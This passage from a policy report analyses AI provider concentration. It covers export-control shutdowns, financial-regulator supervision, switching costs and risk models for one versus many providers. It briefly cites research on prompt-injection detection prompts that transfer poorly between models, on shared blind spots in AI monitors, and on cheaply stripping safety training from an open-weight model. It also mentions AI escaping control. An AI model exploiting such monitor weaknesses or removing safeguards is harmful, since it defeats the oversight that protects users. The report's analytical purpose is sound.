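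Other governments objected to the dependence as well as the order. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a wider choice of models (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, concluded in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical.

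Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, and European companies were alarmed by a cut-off with no warning and no appeal (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised affected companies to find every tool that used the models, even indirectly, and to check whether a replacement would meet their promises to customers and their rules on data.

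The direct losses were probably modest. The models had been available for only three days, so few organizations could have depended on them yet, except those whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's latest model. Most customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8. An order covering every Claude model would have done far more damage, and that possibility explains much of the alarm abroad.

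### How financial regulators watch shared suppliers

European and British financial regulators already supervise technology companies that large parts of the financial industry depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets used these registers to identify critical suppliers. By combining the registers, the authorities can see where many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single bank could detect.

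Britain's critical third parties regime is similar but began with a shorter list.

| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the companies | The three supervisory authorities | The Treasury, advised by the regulators |
| Companies designated | 19 in November 2025, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, from 13 July 2026 |
| Main powers | Request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations; fines in some circumstances | Gather information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
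| Specialist AI developers | None yet | None yet |

The European list also contains data-centre operators, network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* gives an October 2025 cloud outage that disrupted many financial firms as part of the background to Britain's designations. The four designated companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* notes that the same providers can serve thousands of firms. One inspection can therefore find a weakness that affects all of them, including small banks that could not persuade Amazon to let them inspect a data centre.

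Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future and that some had expressed interest in joining, but they gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

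Both regimes have limits. British oversight covers only the services that the companies provide to the financial industry, and the law does not cap how many companies the Treasury can designate, so the list could grow until supervision becomes superficial. In Europe, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Neither regime could have made the US government restore Fable 5, but if banks had recorded their use of it, European regulators could have seen which banks the shutdown affected.

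DORA's overseer can only recommend changes. If a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier. The supplier has little reason to fear this if the banks have no alternative.

### Companies too important to stop

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued large banks because their failure would have hurt too many other people. A regulator could face a similar problem with a dominant AI provider. If Anthropic's service stopped, for example, its rivals might have capacity for only about a fifth of its users.

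With few companies to watch, a regulator is more likely to find a flaw in a model but may be less able to act on it. Suppose a flaw will cause $3 billion of harm during the month it takes to repair. If customers can't move to another provider, a shutdown might cost them $200 million a day, or $6 billion over the month, so the regulator should leave the faulty model running. If most customers could move and the cost fell to $20 million a day, the total would be $600 million and the regulator should stop the model. A company that knows the regulator may be unable to stop its model has less reason to prevent flaws.

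More precise orders would reduce the problem. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't identify them. Governments could require the largest providers to be able to switch off one function, or to keep serving a verified list of hospitals and other essential users. The partial return of Mythos 5 shows that a provider can serve an approved group while everyone else waits. Checking every user's identity would make this easier but would reduce privacy.

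Using more than one supplier can also make a large customer easier to protect. The Pentagon announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026).

Close supervision can also make regulators dependent on the companies they supervise. Evaluators who need a company's computing power, staff and goodwill may hesitate to criticise it, which adds to the risk of regulatory capture through compliance rules.

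### When a government misuses its control

A government that can stop an unsafe model can also stop a model for political reasons. The June order came about three months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the company's latest trouble. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. One member of the House of Lords saw no hidden agenda. The government did work with Anthropic to restore the models within three weeks, which suggests it wasn't trying to ruin the company. But officials' stated reasons don't explain why rival models that could do the same task stayed available.

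The legal process invited suspicion. The Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Export experts told Reuters that the legal basis was weak because customers use the models remotely and nobody physically exports them. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that kept model testing voluntary and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Developers could not have learned from the published rules what would trigger a shutdown.

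Misuse of regulatory power would do more harm in a concentrated market, because a government could cut off much of a country's AI supply by ordering a few companies to stop. Countries without leading developers are especially exposed. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that they negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee would help only if the other government kept its word in a crisis, so these countries would still need a backup.

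Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to this than the June letter did, because it would limit how long suspensions last and require the Commerce Secretary to justify a suspension if challenged.

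## Model portability and the cost of switching provider

A backup AI model helps only customers who can move their work to it. How easily they can move depends on portability, or how far the prompts, data, tools and workflows built for one model work with another. The switching cost is everything they lose or pay by switching. Changing the software that sends requests to a model is fairly easy, but more of the cost usually comes from getting the new model to behave properly and checking that it does.

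### What moves and what stays behind

Consider an insurer's customer-service assistant. When a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe, the software searches the insurer's documents, adds the relevant passages to a prompt and sends it to a model. The model may ask the software to look up her account before it answers. Some parts of this application are much easier to move than others:

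| Layer | What moves unchanged | What the insurer must redo | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request format | The text of each request | Settings that only one provider offers | A gateway, which translates requests for several providers |
| Prompts | The wording | Instructions that suit only the old model | Test questions with known answers |
| Tool connections | The tools themselves | Instructions on when to use them | Model Context Protocol, an open standard |
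| Fine-tuned weights | The training examples | The fine-tuning, if the model changes | Keeping a copy of every example |
| Search index | The documents | The index, if the embedding model changes | An open-weight embedding model |
| Stored memory | Exported conversations | Summaries in a provider's own format | Storing memory as plain text |
| Safety tests | The test cases | The tests, on the new model | Automated testing |
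| Data transfer | The data | Nothing, but there may be a fee | Limits on exit fees |
| Spending commitment | Nothing | The contract | Short terms, or credit that covers any model |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. The software finds relevant passages by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of the question. Different embedding models give the same passage different numbers, so the insurer can't use a new embedding model to search an index built with an old one. It can keep the index if it changes only the model that writes the answers. But if it gets both models from one provider, it could lose both at once.

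When the insurer fine-tunes a closed model, the provider normally keeps the fine-tuned weights, and the insurer can take only the examples it supplied if it switches provider. The insurer can usually move the fine-tuned weights of an open-weight model to another host, but it can't apply them to a different model.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A developer can connect a tool once and use it with many models. The protocol standardizes the connection but not when a model uses the tool, so a new model might call an account lookup tool too often or not at all.

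### How well prompts carry over

Researchers measure how well prompts transfer by tuning a prompt for one model and giving it, unchanged, to another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) did this with chess puzzles for 49 pairs of models. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5 to 17.6 percent.

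A prompt tuned for one model usually gives another model only part of the benefit. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks generally helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the untuned prompt. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tuned prompts to make creative writing more varied and novel. On a small Qwen model, prompts tuned for two other companies' models gave 64 to 67 percent of the gain in variety and 79 to 83 percent of the gain in novelty that the Qwen model's own tuned prompts gave.

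Some styles of prompt seem to transfer between models better than others. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts for separating overlapping conversations in a group chat. When the researchers moved them from a Qwen model to Google's Gemma, detailed task instructions mostly kept their advantage over the untuned prompt, but another kind of tuned prompt mostly did worse than it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts to the minimum that one model needed. Prompts shortened for a Gemma model worked 96.7 percent of the time on five other models, but those shortened for a Qwen model worked on none of them. A company that has trimmed its prompts to save money may find them harder to move to another model.

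Average scores can hide changes that matter to individual customers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Giving a model a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percent on average but changed about a tenth of the model's answers. An insurer that switched models and compared only average scores could miss many customers whose decisions changed.

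These experiments show whether the benefits of tuning carry over, not how well an application works after a switch. A much better model may do well even with a prompt that suits it poorly.

Safety instructions need the most care. *AEGIS* (2025) tuned a prompt that tells GPT-4.1-mini to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that try to take control of a model. The same prompt detected very different shares of attacks on other models:

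| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for tuning) | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

Switching to a smaller model from the same company would have removed most of the protection, while switching to one of Google's models would have improved it. A customer therefore has to repeat the safety tests on every model it might use, including checking how many harmless messages each one blocks.

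### Whether customers actually switch

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on switching. It combines public data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection, with records of companies' usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies and app developers, while Azure's are probably more established.

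On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to almost 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those companies still sent over 90 percent of their requests to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mainly experimenting. A company that sends 5 percent of its requests to a backup model to keep it tested would look the same in these figures, so some may be better prepared to switch than they appear.

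A company that uses two models may still rely on one developer. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure during the study, so many of these companies were probably choosing between versions of GPT. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models. An app can use several because its users prefer different ones, even if each user relies on just one.

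When customers change models, they often stay with the same developer. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Changing models on OpenRouter takes little more than a new model name in each request, so the request format doesn't explain why customers stayed with Anthropic. They may have tuned their prompts for Claude or preferred its answers, but the usage data don't show which.

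Market shares on OpenRouter changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. This doesn't prove that existing applications switched providers, because a provider can lose share without losing a customer. If it handles 50 of 100 requests and the market doubles, its share falls to 25 percent when all the new requests go elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have grown from new requests, since its arrival had little visible effect on other models.

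Low prices alone have not persuaded most customers to switch to open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these models cost 87 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. But the open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent in December, after xAI released a popular closed model for coding. Benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or customers may worry about privacy and support.

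Customers respond much more to price when choosing between hosts of the same model than when choosing between models. Among companies hosting the same open-weight model, a 1 percent lower price was associated with about 1.1 percent more use. Across different models, *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. These figures probably overstate the difference, because better models cost more, which hides some of the effect of price, and OpenRouter's software often chooses the cheaper host automatically. They still fit the idea that changing hosts is easy and changing models is hard.

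### The cost of moving one application

Suppose the insurer's assistant handles a million requests a month at 3 cents each, a bill of $30,000. It uses 40 prompts, ten tools, one fine-tuned model and an index of two million passages averaging 500 tokens. A day of an engineer's time costs $1,000. The following estimates are illustrative:

| One-off cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Request format and tools | 10 days | $10,000 |
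| Prompts | Half a day each | $20,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 days and $2,000 of computing | $12,000 |
| Search index | 5 days, and 10 cents per million tokens | $5,100 |
| Stored memory | 3 days | $3,000 |
| Quality and safety tests | 20 days | $20,000 |
| Running both models | Two weeks | $15,000 |
| Data transfer | 1,000 gigabytes at 9 cents each | $90 |
| Total | | $85,190 |

Prompts and tests make up almost half the total, and moving the data costs almost nothing. The work would take two engineers about seven weeks, so the insurer couldn't start it during an outage and expect to finish in time.

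The main recurring change is the monthly bill. If the new model costs 20 percent less, the insurer saves $6,000 a month and recovers the cost of switching in about 14 months. If it also has to pay for the last two months of a $30,000-a-month commitment, the one-off cost rises to about $145,000 and takes two years to recover. By then, both models will probably be out of date. If the new model costs 87 percent less and does the job equally well, the insurer would recover the cost in three to six months.

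The insurer could instead keep its old model and prepare the new one as a backup. Preparing it would cost almost as much as a full move, and retesting it three days a month would add $36,000 a year. If an hour without the assistant costs $5,000, the retesting pays for itself once the backup prevents about seven hours of downtime a year.

These figures leave out staff retraining, because the insurer's customers never see which model they are using. Switching costs more where employees work directly with a chatbot, as federal workers do, because they have formed habits around it.

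A company can make switching faster by preparing for it from the start. Lightsource, which builds its products on several developers' models, says that changing models takes it days rather than quarters because of the systems it has built around them. This is one company's account of its own work, but it's plausible for a business that already has good automated tests. The Pentagon's users expected replacing Claude to take months, but they also had to get the new model working inside classified systems.

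### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to leave their provider. A customer gives up to two months' notice, and the provider then normally has up to 30 days to help complete the move. The Act's text on EUR-Lex allows up to seven months if the provider can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can also ask for more time.

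The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) explains when charges for switching must end:

- Since 11 January 2024, providers have been able to charge only what the switch costs them.
- From 12 January 2027, they can charge nothing for switching, including for moving the data out.
- Even after that date, they can bill customers who use two services in parallel for the cost of moving data between them.

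The exception for parallel use matters for resilience because a customer with a live backup is using two services, and may therefore keep paying data fees that a customer leaving altogether would avoid.

The Act gives customers less help with long commitments. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says that customers can end even a fixed-term contract early, but that the provider can charge a penalty if it disclosed the penalty before they signed. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that the Act has no detailed rules for customers who have paid two or three years in advance. The ban on switching charges would save the insurer $90 on data transfer, but the insurer could still owe a penalty close to the $60,000 remaining on its commitment.

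It's less clear whether these rules cover AI models. They apply to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *data processing service* that the term can include new kinds of service but excludes those that provide only a function made possible by data processing, such as music streaming. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* adds that not all online software necessarily qualifies. A model that a company calls from its own software through a cloud platform looks very much like the services the Act was meant to cover, but a subscription to a finished chatbot is harder to classify.

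Even where the Act applies, it can't ensure that a new provider's model will behave like the old one. Customers can export their inputs, their outputs and the records their use created. That should cover prompts, conversations and training examples, but it excludes the provider's trade secrets, so customers can't export a closed model's weights. An index of embeddings probably counts as output, but customers can't use it without access to the model that made it. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers achieve equivalent results elsewhere.

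In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting custom-made services and smaller providers from most of the switching duties, for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) explains that the ban on switching charges would still apply. Draft opinions from two European Parliament committees would delete the exemptions, partly because providers might relabel standard services as custom-made. Exempting small providers would help them compete but make it harder for their customers to leave.

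The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that national governments agreed on their position in October. It isn't law yet, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, after the ban on switching charges takes effect. The closest American counterpart, memorandum M-25-22, covers only government purchases.

### When a fallback works

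OpenRouter and similar services can send a request to a second model when the first doesn't respond. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if the routing service is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, it adds almost nine hours of downtime a year. A customer that needs better protection can get it by also keeping a direct connection to each provider.

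This calculation holds only if the two providers run on separate infrastructure and the second has room for extra users. An important customer can pay to reserve capacity, which raises the cost of the backup.

Testing has to continue after setup because providers keep updating their models. The insurer could send 5 percent of its ordinary requests to the backup, which would give it 50,000 real answers a month to check. If the two models cost about the same, this would add little to the bill.

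Automatic routing does very little about bad answers, because the router can detect a missing reply but not a wrong one. To catch mistakes, the insurer would have to send each question to both models and investigate when the answers differ, which would roughly double its bill. It would still miss the errors that the two models share.

### Open-weight models and self-hosting

An open-weight model lets a customer change hosts without changing models, so the prompts and fine-tuning can stay as they are. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts on OpenRouter, while most closed models had only one. But 137 open-weight models had just one host, so a customer should check that a model has others before relying on being able to switch. Hosts may also limit how much text a model can process at once or run it with less numerical precision, so the customer needs to test whether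 the answers differ.

A company can also run the model on its own machines. The following comparison uses the insurer's million requests a month. It applies the 87 percent price difference to the hosted open-weight model and assumes that self-hosting takes two servers, each with eight H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour:

| | Hosted closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
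|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly computing cost | $30,000 | $3,900 | About $23,400 |
| If the service stops | Wait, or change models | Move to another host, if there is one | Use the second server |
| If the developer withdraws the model | Change models | Keep using it while a host offers it | Keep using it |
| Who installs fixes | Provider | Host | The company |

In this example, self-hosting costs about six times as much as renting the same model because the insurer's chips would sit idle much of the time and it would need staff to maintain them. For a company with steadier, heavier use, the cost of self-hosting would be closer to the rental price.

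The insurer pays more to protect itself against a shutdown like that of Fable 5, although a government could still make it illegal to use the insurer's own copy.

Storing the weights as an emergency reserve is much cheaper than running them all the time, but a company without its own chips would have to rent some during the emergency, when prices may be high. A hospital could instead keep one server ready with a smaller model for its most urgent tasks and let the rest wait. It would have to test the smaller model on those tasks first. An open-weight model trained on a closed model's answers may also have learned some of the closed model's mistakes.

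## Weighing resilience against oversight in the design of rules

A single AI provider is easier to oversee, but with several providers, some services keep working when one fails. The net benefit of a rule that reduces the number of providers depends on how much safer close oversight makes those that remain. A simple calculation shows how much safer they would have to be. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

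### One provider against ten

Suppose 100 institutions, such as banks and hospitals, each depend on an AI model, and every model has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year. Suppose also that harm equals the square of the number of institutions hit, because people can turn to another bank or hospital when only a few are in trouble. A failure at 10 institutions then does 100 units of harm, and a failure at all 100 does 10,000, which is 100 times as much.

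Researchers used similar reasoning about banks after the 2008 financial crisis. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* studies a regulator that cares most about avoiding many bank failures at once. A bank that spreads its investments is less likely to fail, but if all banks spread theirs in the same way, they can fail together. Harvard's *A plan for better banking* (2011) explains that making each bank safer can make the whole system more dangerous.

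If all 100 institutions use one provider, expected harm is 0.02 × 100² = 200 a year.

Now suppose ten providers serve 10 institutions each. If K of them fail, harm is (10K)², or 100 × K². The expected value of K² is the variance of K plus the square of its mean, which is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. With independent failures the variance is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.196, so

expected harm = 100 × (0.196 + 0.2²) = 23.6

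If the failures have a correlation of 0.7, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 times as large (the same factor that reduces the effective number of independent models), and

expected harm = 100 × (0.196 × 7.3 + 0.2²) ≈ 147

The table adds a correlation of 0.42, which Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of leading models from different companies.

| Arrangement | Expected harm | Cut in the single provider's failure rate needed to match it | Failure rate at which the ten become as harmful as one provider at 2% |
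|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 200 | – | – |
| Ten, correlation 0.7 | 147 | 26% | 2.7% |
| Ten, correlation 0.42 | 98 | 51% | 4.0% |
| Ten, independent | 23.6 | 88% | 10.4% |

For a single provider to match ten independent ones, its regulator would have to prevent about seven of every eight serious failures, including kinds nobody has seen before. If the ten providers were highly correlated, the regulator would have to prevent only about one in four, which seems achievable.

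The last column covers the possibility that a regulator supervises each provider less well when it has ten to watch. If the providers' failures have a correlation of 0.7, the ranking reverses once each provider's failure rate rises from 2 percent to more than 2.7 percent. If the failures are independent, the ranking reverses only if weaker oversight makes each provider fail five times as often.

Nobody knows how much oversight lowers the failure rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Competition could also raise or lower the rate. The same report warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. By contrast, a theoretical paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), finds that competition among the businesses that use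 an AI model generally leads to more investment in its safety, because they will pay more for a model that causes them fewer losses.

For any number of equal providers, m, with failure rate p and correlation r,

expected harm = 10,000 × [p² + p(1 − p) × (r + (1 − r) ÷ m)]

Only the term (1 − r) ÷ m depends on the number of providers. A second provider halves it, which achieves half the reduction in expected harm possible from adding providers, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.42, expected harm falls from 200 with one provider to 143 with two, 124 with three and 98 with ten.

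The calculation assumes that every failure lasts equally long. It leaves out whether surviving providers have room for extra customers and the danger that a government will misuse its control over a single provider. The correlation of 0.42 comes from test questions, and serious failures may be more or less correlated than wrong answers. The result also depends on measuring harm as the square of the number of institutions hit. If harm equalled the number itself, it would average 2 a year under every arrangement, and only oversight would make a difference.

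### Keeping more providers in the market

One way to protect small companies is to scale duties to a developer's size, as the FRONTIER Act would. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from compute governance and review thresholds at least once a year. California's law has been in effect since January 2026, but it covers too few companies for anyone to tell whether it has helped newcomers.

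A high compute threshold will exempt some dangerous models from the rules. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with less than a thousandth of the compute in California's threshold. President Biden's 2023 order addressed this with a threshold of 10²³ operations, instead of 10²⁶, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A low threshold for one dangerous field burdens far fewer companies than a low threshold for everyone.

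Governments can also give developers computing power, as Sastry and colleagues discuss. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, in July 2025. If each chip ran at the speed of an H100, the machine would need about a year and a half to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than two months for one of 10²⁵. Renting that many chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $95 million a year. A government could support good specialised models with this money, but not a rival to the leading ones.

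Specialised models may be the better purchase anyway. Suppose three equal providers have failures with a correlation of 0.42, and a fourth joins them. Expected harm falls from 124 to 115 if the fourth resembles the other three, and to 84 if its failures are independent of theirs. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) recommends subsidies for systems trained on less common data, which are the most likely to fail at different times from the rest. These systems would have to be about as reliable as the others, and a hospital would also need someone to run the service and answer support calls.

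Setting the limit as a fixed number of chips per company, as on the national route in the unenforced AI Diffusion rule, could make export approvals more open to small clouds. American clouds now have a licence exemption in five countries. BIS could also extend it to a few local clouds that accept inspections and see whether chips go missing. More sites would mean more inspections and more chances for smuggling. If the new clouds hosted the same AI models as the old ones, they would help only with outages.

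### Testing many providers on a small budget

A shared public testing facility would make a market with many providers cheaper to oversee. Suppose a good test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $2 million to develop and $50,000 to run. Ten developers working separately would spend a total of $20.5 million, compared with $2.5 million if they shared a test. Singapore tried a related idea in 2025, when its AI Verify Foundation paired specialist testers with companies that were already using generative AI. That pilot tested finished applications, not frontier models.

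The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the EU's financial system. A 2025 report from its scientific advisers, *AI and systemic risk*, argues that national supervisors should share the cost of monitoring AI, especially if they have to test models before banks can use them. The report gives the small number of AI providers as a reason, but sharing would save more if there were many providers.

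Pooling can create a monoculture among the testers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that AI monitors built on one foundation model share a blind spot that a supervisor cannot remove by adding more of them. A public facility would need AI graders from several developers and some human graders, or every provider could pass the same flawed test.

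Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's evaluation instead of repeating it. The EU and the United States do this for most inspections of medicine factories. The closest example in AI is a clause in California's SB 53 that lets developers report incidents under a federal rule rather than the state's, if the state has designated the federal rule as equivalent. National AI safety institutes ran joint tests of AI agents in 2025, which was a step towards common methods but not an agreement to accept each other's evaluations.

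If governments accepted each other's evaluations, small developers would gain most, since each extra evaluation is a fixed cost. But each model would get fewer independent checks. If two countries' tests each miss a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time, and do so independently, both miss it only 4 percent of the time. If the second country accepts the first one's result, the chance of missing the flaw is 20 percent. Governments could recognise each other's paperwork and routine tests but repeat the few tests for catastrophic dangers.

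### Limiting the damage when a model fails

Requiring institutions to have a fallback plan reduces harm without changing the number of providers. If half the institutions in the calculation could carry on without their AI model, a failure would hit half as many and do a quarter of the harm. Expected harm with one provider would fall from 200 to 50, below the 147 for ten highly correlated providers without fallbacks.

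This works only if the fallback is usable. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a plan without staff or money behind it "is not a control". Its example is a bank whose chatbot answers customers. If the bank keeps a call centre that can handle the extra work, it can manage without the chatbot, but every year without a failure makes it more tempting to cut the call centre. Another bank that has scrapped its old software for detecting suspicious payments has nothing to go back to when the AI replacement fails.

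The paper also recommends that firms set limits on wrong answers as well as downtime, because a bank that measures only downtime would never switch to its fallback if a model's decisions slowly got worse.

British financial firms are already testing part of this approach, because they must set a limit on disruption to each important service and stay within it. That duty has applied in full since 2025, including to services that depend on AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, has told firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes quarterly AI "fire drills". In its simulations, limiting how far people depend on AI reduced market volatility by 26 percent, more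 than any other single measure tested. The main cost of fallbacks is paying for people and systems that a firm seldom needs.

Reporting shared dependence on AI models would show regulators where fallbacks matter most. Each institution would list its AI models, who hosts them and which services need them, and a regulator would combine the lists. A European Central Bank paper of November 2026 calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The technology registers that EU financial firms already keep under DORA are the nearest thing to a trial of this reporting. Adding AI models to them should cost little, but an attacker could use the combined list to choose which supplier to hit, so regulators would have to protect it.

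Limiting one model's share of a critical sector is the most direct remedy for monoculture. Regulators already restrict how much a bank can lend to a single borrower. The ESRB's advisers mention such limits among existing tools, but they think provider concentration and model uniformity may require fundamental changes beyond current financial rules. The EU's systemic-risk authorities have no power over AI providers, most of which are outside the EU.

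Although a cap on market share limits concentration directly, it may reduce expected harm only slightly. When providers have unequal market shares, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1 ÷ m in the formula. At a correlation of 0.42, Menlo's estimated shares of 55, 31, 9 and 5 percent give an expected harm of 133. A 40 percent cap that changed them to 40, 35, 20 and 5 percent would lower it to 123. That gain could disappear if some institutions had to accept a less reliable model. A cap would help more in a sector where everyone used one provider, since a 50 percent cap there would cut expected harm from 200 to 143.

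*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* proposes limiting correlation directly, with a tentative ceiling of 0.5 for the most important financial institutions. In its simulations, reducing correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 lowered a risk multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. Measurement is a problem because a bank could pass or fail depending on how its regulator adjusted for hard questions. No regulator appears to have tried either kind of cap. A gentler option is to make buying rules flexible enough for firms to choose and change suppliers. The British trade association techUK took up this subject in November, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

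Companies can also create their own monocultures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a series of failures at Amazon's online store in March 2026, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its own coding agent, Kiro. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, but Amazon disputed this. The company had also cut many corporate jobs, so the case is weak evidence against relying on one tool.

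### When a single failure would be catastrophic

Having many providers is dangerous when a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, the victims would include people who had never used it. The relevant risk is then the chance that at least one provider fails, which is 2 percent a year with one provider and 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) with ten independent providers. Each of the ten would have to cut its failure rate to 0.2 percent for the group to be as safe as the single provider.

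Correlation lowers the risk when a failure at any one provider would be catastrophic. If all ten providers have the same outcome 70 percent of the time and otherwise fail independently, their failures have a correlation of 0.7, and the chance of at least one failure is about 7 percent. Ten independent providers are the worst arrangement for catastrophic failures, although a single provider is the worst for ordinary ones.

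Differences in judgment add to the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, someone will take it more often than is best. If five developers each have a model too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is to discourage anyone from acting alone. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his coauthors concede that history does not clearly support this principle.

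Fines don't solve the problem, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Sastry and colleagues say that governments prefer to penalize most harms afterwards, but that harm of this kind justifies controls in advance. No one can recall a model once its weights are public, and other people can then remove its safety training. Researchers did this to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat for $200, using a single chip.

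Some proposals would therefore deliberately reduce the number of frontier developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a project led by the United States and its allies that would cut frontier efforts "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It admits that this could stifle different approaches and impose one method of pre-training on everyone.

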